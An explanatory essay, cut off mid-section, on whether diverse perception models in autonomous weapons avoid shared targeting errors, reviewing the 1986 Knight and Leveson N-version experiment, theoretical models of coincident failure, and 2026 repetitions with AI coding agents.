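# Can a mixed fleet of targeting models prevent shared errors?

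## What a shared error is, and two ways to diversify a fleet

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without human approval of each one. To do this, it needs a perception model, which is software that labels the object in front of the weapon using the signal from a camera or another sensor. Today this software is usually a neural network. Armies buy munitions in large numbers, and the units of one type normally carry copies of one model. If that model labels a certain civilian truck as a rocket launcher, every copy is liable to do so, and a fleet could attack many such trucks before anyone understood why. Engineers have long used design diversity against faults that repeat across copies, building several versions of a system differently so that they do not share faults. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists railway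 signalling, Airbus flight controls and nuclear reactor protection among its uses. Whether it would help with targeting depends on the extent to which different models make mistakes on different objects.

### How a perception model classifies an object

Software of this kind is already in use at the front in Ukraine, mostly with a person making the final decision. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons* that more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision are in use against enemy targets, and that a human operator makes the final decision on each attack. Some of the software only follows a target that somebody has already picked. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* defines this kind of machine vision as allowing a drone to store an image of a target and stay locked on while the target moves. Classification is a different task,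 in which the software itself has to identify the object.

First, a detector marks out a patch of the image that may contain an object. The patch enters the network as a grid of numbers, and each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a set of weights and adds the results. During training, engineers run labelled pictures through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. The last layer produces one score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score becomes the label if that score clears a threshold. In a fully autonomous weapon, a label on the target list is enough to start an attack.

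The list of target classes can be coarse. *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system* (Euromaidan Press, 2024) describes ZIR, a drone module with classes for infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks. A minivan carrying soldiers and one carrying a family fall into the same class. The module also fits any first-person-view attack drone, multicopter or fixed-wing, so a fleet of different aircraft may run a single model.

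The network also gives scores, often high ones, to objects outside its training set. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025) examines "confusers", objects that resemble a target but are absent from the training data, and traces the problem to overconfidence, with the network producing similar outputs for real targets and confusers. In an older experiment, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced images that look like static or wavy lines to a person, but that networks labelled as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. A high threshold is therefore weak protection against a blind spot, meaning a kind of object or scene that a model reliably gets wrong.

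Two copies of a network have identical weights, so they give the same output for the same input. Munitions record slightly different pictures because distance, angle and dust vary, so a marginal error may appear in one munition and not in its neighbour. A blind spot is an error that persists despite these differences.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, then a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, argued that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to be present in all identical weapons. A military should therefore add up the damage that every weapon of a type could do if all of them began to fail at the same time. Even if autonomous weapons failed less often than weapons under human control, one failure across a fleet could cause mass civilian casualties, fratricide "across the battlefront" or escalation in a crisis. People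 also attack the wrong targets, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make precisely the same mistake in the same way. This is plausible but not measured, and soldiers with the same faulty briefing can share an error too. Scharre recommends teaming people with machines wherever possible, whereas design diversity is an attempt to give the machines some of the variety he finds in people.

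### Independence, error correlation and the shared fraction

Call each of several systems that do the same job a version. Two versions have failure independence if the failure of one tells you nothing about whether the other fails on the same input. The chance that both fail is then the product of the separate chances:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

If versions fail independently and each fails on 10% of inputs, two will both fail on 1% and three will all fail on 0.1%. Much of the appeal of diversity is how quickly shared failures become rarer as versions are added.

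A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input, whatever the reason. Even independent versions sometimes fail together, at a rate found by multiplying their individual failure rates. A common-mode failure is a coincident failure with a shared cause. In the lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*, Marvin Rausand divides that cause into a root cause, which explains why one item fails, and a coupling factor, which explains why several do. In a weapon, the root cause might be that the training data contained no trucks with pipe racks, and the coupling factor might be that all the munitions run the same weights. Rausand advises finding coupling factors by looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, function and environment. Changing the model in some of the weapons removes only some of these similarities.

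Error correlation is the degree to which versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Bishop measures it with a ratio, D, which is the observed rate of coincident failure divided by the product of the versions' individual failure rates. For two independent versions, D is 1. For two copies of a model that fails on 10% of inputs, the observed rate is 10%, the product is 1%, and D is 10. D can also be below 1. Bishop reports that in an experiment with reactor protection programs, some pairs of faults never caused failures on the same input, because one program's fault could only produce a wrong "1" and the other's only a wrong "0".

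Building models separately does not by itself bring D down to 1. Suppose that half of all civilian vehicle types are so easy that no model gets them wrong, and that on the other half every model has a 20% chance of error, independently of the others. Each model then errs on 10% of all types. Two models err together on 4% of the hard half, which is 2% of all types, twice the 1% that the product rule gives for two 10% models. They share these errors because the same types are hard for both, even if neither team copied the other. Eckhardt and Lee gave this explanation in a 1985 theoretical analysis, and in 1986 Knight and Leveson reported an experiment with 27 separately written missile-launch programs that refuted independence. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini therefore treat independence as untenable in *Modelling software design diversity*, so an assessor has to estimate the dependence between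 the particular versions at hand. For driverless cars, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) treats the correlation between failures as the key factor in how much diversity helps.

A simple measure of the dependence is the shared fraction, the part of each version's failures that affects all versions at once. Reliability engineers call it the beta factor. If a model has a 10% chance of a certain error and the shared fraction is one half, then 5 of those 10 percentage points come from causes that affect every model together. Rausand points out that this measure covers only failures that affect either one item or all of them. It therefore fits badly when two of three models were built from the same pre-trained network and the third was not. He also reports that engineers using the checklist in IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, obtain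 values between 1% and 10% for plant equipment such as sensors and valves. Neural networks that learn from overlapping collections of pictures may have a much larger shared fraction, and only measuring the models themselves could settle it.

### Ninety munitions and one kind of truck

"Diversity" covers two remedies for shared errors. In voting inside the weapon, each munition carries several models that evaluate the same object, and a rule combines their outputs. In a mixed fleet, each munition carries only one model, but the model varies across munitions. In a uniform fleet, by contrast, every munition runs the same model.

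Suppose 90 munitions each encounter one farm truck carrying irrigation pipes in a rack. Any given model has a 10% chance of having a blind spot for this type of truck, in which case it labels the truck as a rocket launcher every time. Nobody knows in advance which models have the blind spot. Each munition whose model has it carries out a wrongful engagement, an attack on a person or object that the weapon has misidentified as a lawful target.

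The uniform fleet has a 10% chance of making 90 wrongful engagements and a 90% chance of making none, for an average of 9.

If the 90 munitions are instead split evenly among three independent models, the chance that no model has the blind spot is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. The chance that exactly one model has it is 24.3%, two 2.7%, and all three 0.1%, which would lead to 30, 60 and 90 wrongful engagements respectively. The average is still 9, because each munition still has a 10% chance of running a model with the blind spot, and the expected total is the sum of those chances whether or not they are correlated. The chance of losing all 90 trucks falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the chance of losing at least some rises from 10% to 27.1%.

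The variety among people that Scharre describes is the extreme case of this same tradeoff. If 90 soldiers each had an independent 10% chance of making the mistake, an average of 9 would again make it. It would be practically impossible for all 90 to make it, and practically certain (99.99%) that at least one would.

With a two-of-three vote inside each weapon, a munition attacks the truck only if at least two of its three models have the blind spot. If the models are independent, the chance of this is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.8%, and the expected number of wrongful engagements falls to 2.5. But every munition carries the same three models, so the fleet is still uniform, and the average of 2.5 comes from a 2.8% chance that all 90 munitions attack. All 90 are 28 times as likely to attack as in the mixed fleet.

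The figures for both remedies assume independence. The table shows how they change as the shared fraction rises while each model's own chance of having the blind spot stays at 10%.

| Fleet | Shared fraction | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one | Chance of all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, one model | – | 9 | 10% | 10% |
| Mixed, three models | 0 | 9 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Mixed, three models | 10% | 9 | 25.6% | 1.1% |
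| Mixed, three models | 50% | 9 | 19.2% | 5.0% |
| Two-of-three vote | 0 | 2.5 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Two-of-three vote | 10% | 3.0 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Two-of-three vote | 50% | 5.2 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Either remedy | 100% | 9 | 10% | 10% |

The mixed fleet's protection against the worst case is the most sensitive to small amounts of sharing. A shared fraction of 10%, the top of the industrial range for sensors, makes losing all 90 trucks about eleven times as likely as it would be if the models' errors were independent. The vote loses its advantage more gradually. If the three models share the blind spot completely, neither mixing the fleet nor voting helps.

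Which column matters depends on the harm one wants to avoid. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) separates three measures for safety software: the expected number of failures, the chance of at least one failure over a system's working life, and the chance of ending up with a system worse than some limit. Diversity can look good on one measure and poor on another, as it does here. The driver of a single farm truck faces the same 10% risk with either fleet. A government that fears a massacre or an accidental war may still prefer the mixed fleet, because it considers one disaster with 90 dead worse than three with 30. Someone who counts every death equally has no reason to prefer it on these numbers.

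The example also assumes that all 90 munitions are committed before anyone examines the first strike. If they flew one at a time, an alert commander could stop a uniform fleet after one wrongful engagement. Scharre treats the delay between a failure and its correction as one of the main factors that determine the damage. His example is the Harpy, a munition that can circle for more than two and a half hours searching for radars and that operators may be unable to recall after launch. Once the error is discovered, a mixed fleet has an advantage because the commander can ground the 30 munitions with the faulty model and keep using the rest.

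Adding munitions does not help. With 900 copies of one model, the chance that all of them attack is still 10%. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves the general point for fleets of AI agents in finance. As the fleet grows, the risk peculiar to each agent diversifies away, but the risk from a shared model does not. The paper also proves that some common risk remains even when every agent runs a different model and the shocks are independent, if the agents' responsiveness varies with their environment. Trading losses are only loosely analogous to misidentified trucks, but smoke or dusk could plausibly create common risk in the same way, by making every model worse at once.

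Models can also come to share a blind spot before any of them is built. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) lists confusing independent development with design diversity as a common pitfall, because separate teams left to themselves often make the same design choices. In Bishop's review of software experiments, the specification was the major cause of common faults, and a weapon's specification includes its list of classes. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged cars and buses with tanks and military trucks into one "vehicle" class so that the researchers could test models trained on civilian pictures. If an army ordered targeting models with such a class list from three contractors, none of the models could tell a bus from a tank, even if the contractors never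 spoke to one another.

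## The 1986 launch interceptor experiment

Software engineers long hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes, and N-version programming depends on this. Several teams write the same program, a computer runs all the versions on the same input, and a voter takes the majority answer. Bishop traces the idea to a 1977 paper by L. Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and fail independently, a two-of-three vote fails on only about three inputs in a million. Some engineers concluded that buyers could accept less reliable versions and spend less on testing, and one suggestion was to order the programs by mail from hobbyists.

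In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson doubted that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They expected people who solve the same hard problem to make mistakes in the same places. Earlier experiments could not show whether they were right. In two of them, the researchers counted an answer as correct whenever the versions agreed, which would have hidden any shared error.

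### One specification, 27 programs

The test problem came from an aerospace company and was part of a hypothetical anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points in a plane, which represent radar echoes, and determines whether to launch an interceptor at whatever produced them. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. Settings supplied with each input specify which conditions count and whether "and" or "or" joins them. The program signals a launch only if every relevant combination holds.

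The best-known test of software diversity concerned an engagement decision. Its programs applied explicit rules to clean numbers, an important difference from perception models, which learn their weights from images.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote the program in Pascal from the same specification. All were graduate students or final-year undergraduates. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with one another and answered questions by email. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. The students could consult textbooks, since competing companies would consult the same ones. Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Each had a different set of cases, because a common set might have filtered out faults that the programs shared.

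The researchers ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program, which had already been tested on several million cases. For each case, a program returned 241 true-or-false values, consisting of the launch decision and 240 intermediate results. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of the 241 values differed from the reference, so a failure was not always a wrong launch decision. Each case represented an unusual radar event. If one occurred every ten minutes, a million would take about twenty years.

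### 1,255 shared failures where independence predicts 127

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. The worst, version 22, failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1%. A program with that failure rate has about a one in seven chance of passing a test of 200 random cases.

But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. Two failed on 551 of these, three on 343, four on 242, and five to eight on the remaining 119.

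The published failure counts show how many coincident failures to expect under independence. Version 3 failed on 2,297 cases and version 20 on 936. Under independence they should share 0.002297 × 0.000936 × 1,000,000, or about 2 cases. They shared 325, which makes Bishop's ratio D about 150 for this pair. For all 27 versions, with failure rates p1 to p27, the calculation is:

P(none fails) = (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − p27)

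P(exactly one fails) = P(none fails) × [p1/(1 − p1) + p2/(1 − p2) + … + p27/(1 − p27)]

Expected coincident cases = 1,000,000 × [1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)]

With the observed failure rates, the result is about 127. The 2026 Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* arrives at the same number. It also reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and again found far more coincident failures than independence predicts.

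The observed count is thus about ten times the expected one. Knight and Leveson measured the gap with a z statistic, the number of standard deviations between the two counts. A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Their z was 100.51, which corresponds to an expected count of about 126.

Similar training at one university does not explain the result. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 cases that version 8, from Virginia, failed on. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also occurred in other programs.

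### A missing case in geometry

One of the shared faults was in testing whether three radar echoes lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The angle is 0 degrees if that point is at the end of the row and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer checked for only one of the two angles.

This fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, because the surrounding code differed. All 37 occurred on test cases where the first version also failed. If the versions had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than 0.01 cases.

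Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification for such faults, because an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute had exposed its ambiguities and they had rewritten it accordingly. The specification required the program to check whether three points lay on a line, and the programmers who left out a case had misunderstood the geometry. In another shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ when the computer rounds. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures per version, but Knight and Leveson count only eight cases in which it made more than one version fail.

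Even an error-free specification can make failures coincide. Bishop describes how this happens through error masking. Suppose a program outputs "true" when any one of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition then shows in the output only when all the others are false. Call the probability of that P0, and suppose two versions make internal mistakes independently at rates a and b. Their visible failure rates are P0 × a and P0 × b, and they visibly fail together at a rate of P0 × a × b, so D is 1/P0. If the other conditions are all false on one input in ten, D is 10, even though the mistakes are independent.

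The launch interceptor specification contains many such "or" combinations, so Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case for masking. If so, the tenfold excess is a poor guide to other software. But masking is not the whole explanation. In a later NASA experiment, 20 teams wrote a program that computes acceleration from redundant sensors, a task that leaves little room for masking. Shared misunderstandings still limited the average gain from using three versions together to a factor of four.

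For a weapon that uses a neural network, the closest equivalent to programmers forgetting the 180-degree case is several developers leaving the same kind of object out of their training data, such as the farm truck with pipes in its rack. This seems at least as likely as a shared geometry error, because the students worked alone, some of them 3,000 miles apart, whereas developers of perception models often start from the same public pictures. The experiment cannot show how large the effect would be for neural networks.

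### Why separate development is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave the mathematical explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum. They imagine all the programs that developers might write to a given specification. For each input x, a function θ(x) gives the proportion of these programs that fail on it. If θ(x) is high, most developers would get x wrong.

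Now pick two programs from the population at random, without letting one choice influence the other. This is an idealised version of separate development. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, where E is the average and Var the variance, the results are:

P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both programs fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var[θ]

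The product rule predicts (E[θ])². The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard. When it is positive, two programs fail together more often than independence predicts, because the failure of one is a sign that the input is hard.

For the civilian vehicle types in the previous section, θ has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, which gives the 2% found there. The effect is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs, as in an example from Littlewood and colleagues:

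| Input | How often it occurs | Share of programs that fail on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.45% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% |

A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but they both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. The second program prevents only about a third of the first one's failures. If these were targeting models, and a weapon attacked only when both called an object a target, the weapon would still make nearly two thirds of the wrongful attacks it would make with a single model.

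Majority voting does even worse on the hardest inputs. If 60% of all possible programs fail on an input, a two-of-three vote fails on it with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 64.8%, and adding more versions raises that probability. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting is more reliable on average than a single version if there is no input on which more than half of all possible programs fail. An army that suspects most models on the market share a blind spot therefore cannot rely on a vote to remove it.

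When voting helps, the model predicts that it takes more versions than the product rule suggests. In one of their illustrations, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, compared with five if versions failed independently. They chose the distribution of difficulty themselves because they had no data on it. This lack of data is the model's main practical weakness, since estimating θ for even one input would require many separately written programs. The formulas also describe averages over a population, so a particular pair of versions can do better or worse.

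### When different methods can beat independence

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all developers draw from the same population, so they find the same inputs hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller (1989), drops this assumption. Suppose one team has to use method A and the other method B, where a method could be a programming language, a way of testing or any other constraint on the work. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the formula becomes:

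P(both programs fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov[θA, θB]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two versions can fail together less often than independence predicts.

Suppose that half of all inputs are daytime scenes and half are night scenes. Versions built with method A fail on 2% of the daytime scenes and 18% of the night scenes, and versions built with method B fail on 18% of the daytime scenes and 2% of the night scenes. Every version fails on 10% of inputs overall, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1% of inputs. Two A versions fail together on (0.02 × 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.18) / 2, or 1.64%. An A version and a B version fail together on 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%, so the covariance of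 their failures is −0.64 percentage points.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming that a real pair of methods will complement each other like this, with a negative covariance. When Littlewood and Miller computed the correlation from the launch interceptor data, it was positive. The extension still gives a reason to choose methods deliberately, because even if the covariance is positive, versions built by different methods should on average fail together less often than versions built by one method, provided that all the versions are equally reliable.

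That proviso matters because a pair of A versions may be safer than a mixed pair if method B produces much worse programs than method A. The rule of thumb also applies only to systems in which every version must fail for the system to fail. For a two-of-three vote, Littlewood and colleagues report constructed examples in which three different methods do worse than one method used three times, and even worse than three copies of a single program. A buyer who wants voting inside the weapon therefore cannot assume that the most varied set of models is best.

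### The dispute with Avizienis

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the experiment as a test of N-version programming. Knight and Leveson quote these objections at length and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

Most of the objections concerned the way the students had worked. Avizienis wrote that the results measured only "the quality of their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". The students had no prescribed development method and worked from a six-page specification. Joseph thought 200 acceptance cases far too few for life-critical software. At UCLA, teams of two had spent twelve paid summer weeks writing a flight-control program in six languages from a 64-page specification, under strict rules about communication. Avizienis conjectured that a process this rigorous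 would have removed most of the faults before acceptance.

The critics also claimed to have found different results. In the UCLA project, testers removed 82 faults from the six versions before acceptance, only one pair of which was identical. Later testing found five more faults, including one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because voting breaks down when versions fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, an analysis of 20 redundant programs, supports them with its finding that conceptually unrelated errors can also cause coincident failures. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for its six programs, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that it had tested for independence. The team behind NASA's 20-program experiment, which included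 Kelly himself, tested for independence and rejected it.

They also defended their students' work, noting that the programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average, against 0.6% for the NASA programs and 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment by Kelly. They conceded that Kelly's 100 test cases may have been unusually hard. They considered the long UCLA specification a defect because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams little to do differently. They called the UCLA designs "for all practical purposes, identical". Similarly, if a weapons buyer writes requirements detailed enough to make three contractors' models comparable, those requirements could also make the models more alike.

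Joseph also raised an objection that matters more for weapons than for the original problem. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors, because if their errors differ, no majority forms and the system gives no answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a program that gives no answer has failed too. This is right for an interceptor, because a missile gets through while the versions disagree. But a munition circling over farm trucks can hold its fire when its models disagree, which keeps the driver safe. Joseph's definition is therefore better for wrongful engagements. However, it would not have changed the main result. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the vote separately for each output, as a critic had suggested.

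Evidence that Bishop collected a few years later partly supports both sides. In a flight-control project that the University of Iowa and Rockwell ran under a refined form of the UCLA process, 11 of 12 programs were free of known faults after two rounds of acceptance testing, compared with 6 of 27 in the launch interceptor experiment. Careful development does reduce the number of faults that versions can share. But after the first round of testing, the average triple of flight-control programs was only about 13 times as reliable as a single version, compared with 19 times for the launch interceptor programs. The two projects differ too much for a close comparison, but there is no sign here that the stricter process made failures independent.

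Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they had studied, and that a reliability estimate that assumes it may therefore be too optimistic. They objected to relying on N-version programming for extreme reliability, such as the one failure in a billion flight hours expected of critical airliner systems, but they did not reject the method altogether. Butler and Finelli later argued that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate that level of reliability.

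### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Versions that share some failures can still be worth having. Hatton (1997), in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version*, analysed the launch interceptor data and accepted that the failures were dependent. He asked whether a developer with fixed resources should build three versions of ordinary quality and have them vote, or put all the resources into one version.

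Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, reconstruct the comparison between single programs and two-of-three votes. The average single program failed on 698 cases in a million, and the average vote failed on 37. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1. Voting therefore reduced failures 19-fold, compared with more than 600-fold under independence. Hatton argued that a 19-fold improvement is still more than a developer can expect to gain by raising one ordinary program to the state of the art. The abstract of his article, which also appears as *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, calls diverse channels "significantly superior" to the best single programs, especially where failure is expensive. He expected the advantage to grow as reliability targets rise.

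Eight of the 27 individual programs, including the six that never failed, did better than the average triple. If the developers had known which eight these were, one of them would have been enough. But a 200-case test could not identify them. By the method that Littlewood and colleagues describe, a tester would need roughly 125,000 cases without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails on fewer than 37 cases in a million. Hatton's argument is therefore strongest when the buyer cannot tell a good version from a mediocre one. Buyers of perception models are partly in that position. The models' error rates on ordinary test pictures are high enough that a modest number of pictures can rank them, but testing would not reveal a blind spot for an object that the test set lacks.

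Littlewood and colleagues also examined whether voting helps more when the versions are better. They removed the worst launch interceptor programs one at a time to imitate a better development process, and recalculated the gain from voting. The gain fell from 19-fold to 7-fold with four programs removed, then rose to 92-fold with fifteen removed. On the whole, they read this as support for Hatton.

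NASA's 20 programs showed the opposite trend. The researchers had run them in six conditions that simulated different sensor failures. In the four conditions where the programs were most reliable, voting reduced failures by a factor of only 2 to 5. In the two where they were least reliable, it reduced them by factors of 12 and 64. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and conclude that nobody can tell in advance which trend a new project will follow. An army choosing between three contractors' models and one that gets the whole budget therefore can't treat Hatton's 19-fold gain as a forecast. It would have to run the candidate models on the same objects and count how often they fail together.

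## The 2026 repetition with AI coding agents

Writing three versions of a program used to cost about three times as much as writing one, which helped to confine N-version programming to a few safety-critical fields. AI coding agents have cut that cost. A coding agent is a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code) connected to a tool that lets it edit files, run programs and correct its mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave many different agents the launch interceptor specification of 1986 to test whether the agents' programs fail independently.

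### 69 attempts at one specification

The researchers used five tools (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. They collected one program from each of the 69 combinations of tool, model and language. Like the students, the agents received the specification, fifteen worked examples and a function for comparing numbers to six significant digits. The prompt did not suggest an algorithm.

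Programs had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment, and 48 did. Among the other 21 combinations, the agent never produced the required file in twelve, the program crashed immediately in five, and it gave a wrong answer in four. Shape of Code points out that the agents had no chance to repair a rejected program.

Ron and colleagues then ran all 48 programs on the same million random cases and counted failures as in 1986. Of the 48, 27 never failed, compared with 6 of the 27 student programs. (Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the student programs failed at least once, but the original paper gives 21.) The worst agent-written program failed on 10,469 cases.

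Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The observed count is 3.7 times the expected one, compared with ten times in 1986, but this ratio understates the dependence because the worst program inflates the expected count. Excluding that program lowers the expected count to about 31, while the observed count remains 429. Among programs written in the same language, the ratio ranges from 17 for Python to 155 for Pascal. Shape of Code's recalculation gives somewhat different counts for each language, but the gap between observed and expected failures is just as clear.

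The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs. In 121 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the two programs came from different tools, and in 81 they were written in different languages.

The published totals fit a pattern in which sixteen programs failed on the same 419 cases and no others, and two more failed on those 419 and on other cases. In this pattern, another two programs failed on the same 10 cases, and one shared no failures with any other program. The 419 and the 10 make up the 429 coincident failures. For any two of the sixteen programs, Bishop's ratio D is about 2,400, the highest value possible at their failure rate, and the shared fraction is 100%.

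### The wrong circle

Most of the faulty programs went wrong on two of the fifteen launch conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Both depend on whether three radar echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program must find the smallest circle that contains the three echoes. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

The points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 around the midpoint of the first two contains all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. If the specified radius is 8, the points fit, but a program that mistakenly uses the second circle reports that they do not.

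Condition 9 is met if some set of three echoes does not fit in the circle, so a program with the mistake sometimes treats it as met when it is not. The specification combines conditions with "and" and "or" but never with "not", so this error can turn "do not launch" into "launch" but never the reverse. In a two-of-three vote, two programs with the mistake can outvote a correct one and cause a wrong launch. Wrong intermediate results also count as failures, so some of the 419 cases may not have produced a wrong launch.

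Ron and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification, but the circle mistake does not fit that explanation very well. The specification's condition that three points "cannot be contained within or on a circle" is clear enough, and their fault analysis lists the mistake as an implementation error.

They did find one real flaw in the text. Its glossary lets programmers measure an angle either clockwise or counterclockwise, since the conditions should come out the same. They do in exact arithmetic, but the programs compare numbers to six digits, and in borderline cases the two measurements give different answers. Some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview failed for this reason. Knight and Leveson had revised the text before their own experiment, but the flaw remained.

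The agents' shared mistakes resemble the students' in one important respect. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the faults in the 1986 programs and found that the programmers made equivalent logical errors because some parts of the problem were harder than others. They concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent such faults. For the agents, changing the tool or the programming language seems to have been such a minor difference.

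### Why the vote stopped at 419

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a two-of-three vote in each. The table compares the results with those from 1986. Each experiment used one million cases.

| | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
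| Cases on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures of a single program | 698 | 387 |
| Average failures of a two-of-three vote | 37 | 131 |

The average agent-written program failed less often than the average student program. But voting reduced failures 19-fold for the student programs and only threefold for the agent-written ones, so the average vote among agent-written programs failed more than three times as often as the average vote among student programs.

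Eighteen of the 48 programs failed on the 419 shared cases. If a group contained two or three of them, the vote failed on exactly those 419 cases. This was true of 5,406 groups, or 31%. Another 46 groups contained the two programs that shared 10 failures, and so failed on those 10. The remaining 11,844 groups never failed. The average is then:

(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 131

No group did worse than 419 because the only other shared failures were those 10, and a group of three cannot contain both programs that shared them plus two of the eighteen. No group with two of the eighteen did better, because those two always outnumbered the third program.

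Much of the drop in average failures from 387 to 131 comes from outvoting the worst program, which alone accounts for 218 of the 387. When it votes with two others, they correct it on every case outside the shared 419. Among the other 47 programs, voting reduces the average only from 173 to about 123.

Making a random group larger would help only slowly. The eighteen make up 37.5% of the 48 programs, and the chance that they form a majority is 31% in a random group of three, 27% in a group of five and 19% in a group of nine. Choosing which programs to include would help far more, since a group of three with at most one of the eighteen avoids all 419 failures. None of the 11 admitted programs written with Codex failed, so any one of them would have been more reliable than the average group of nine.

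It is difficult to know which programs to choose. A program that fails on 419 cases in a million has a 92% chance of passing a 200-case acceptance test. It takes about 11,000 random cases to have a 99% chance of exposing it. Comparing versions before any goes into service can also help. A program with the circle mistake and one without it will disagree on some of those cases, and an engineer can then work out which is right. Engineers can't find a mistake this way if every version has it.

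### Voting on 224 other problems

The launch interceptor experiment used a single problem, and one mistake about circles dominated the result. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, used simpler programs but covered 224 problems from programming contests. It left out problems on which most programs in an earlier AI-written set had passed nearly every test, and problems that most had failed badly. Twelve language models each wrote five solutions to every problem for each combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles, about 200,000 programs in total.

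The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. They then simulated majority votes among three or five programs and measured how much of the possible benefit each vote achieved:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability of the vote if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

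Reliability here means the proportion of problems on which a program, or a vote, passes every test. An effectiveness of 1 means that voting did as well as it would if the programs failed independently.

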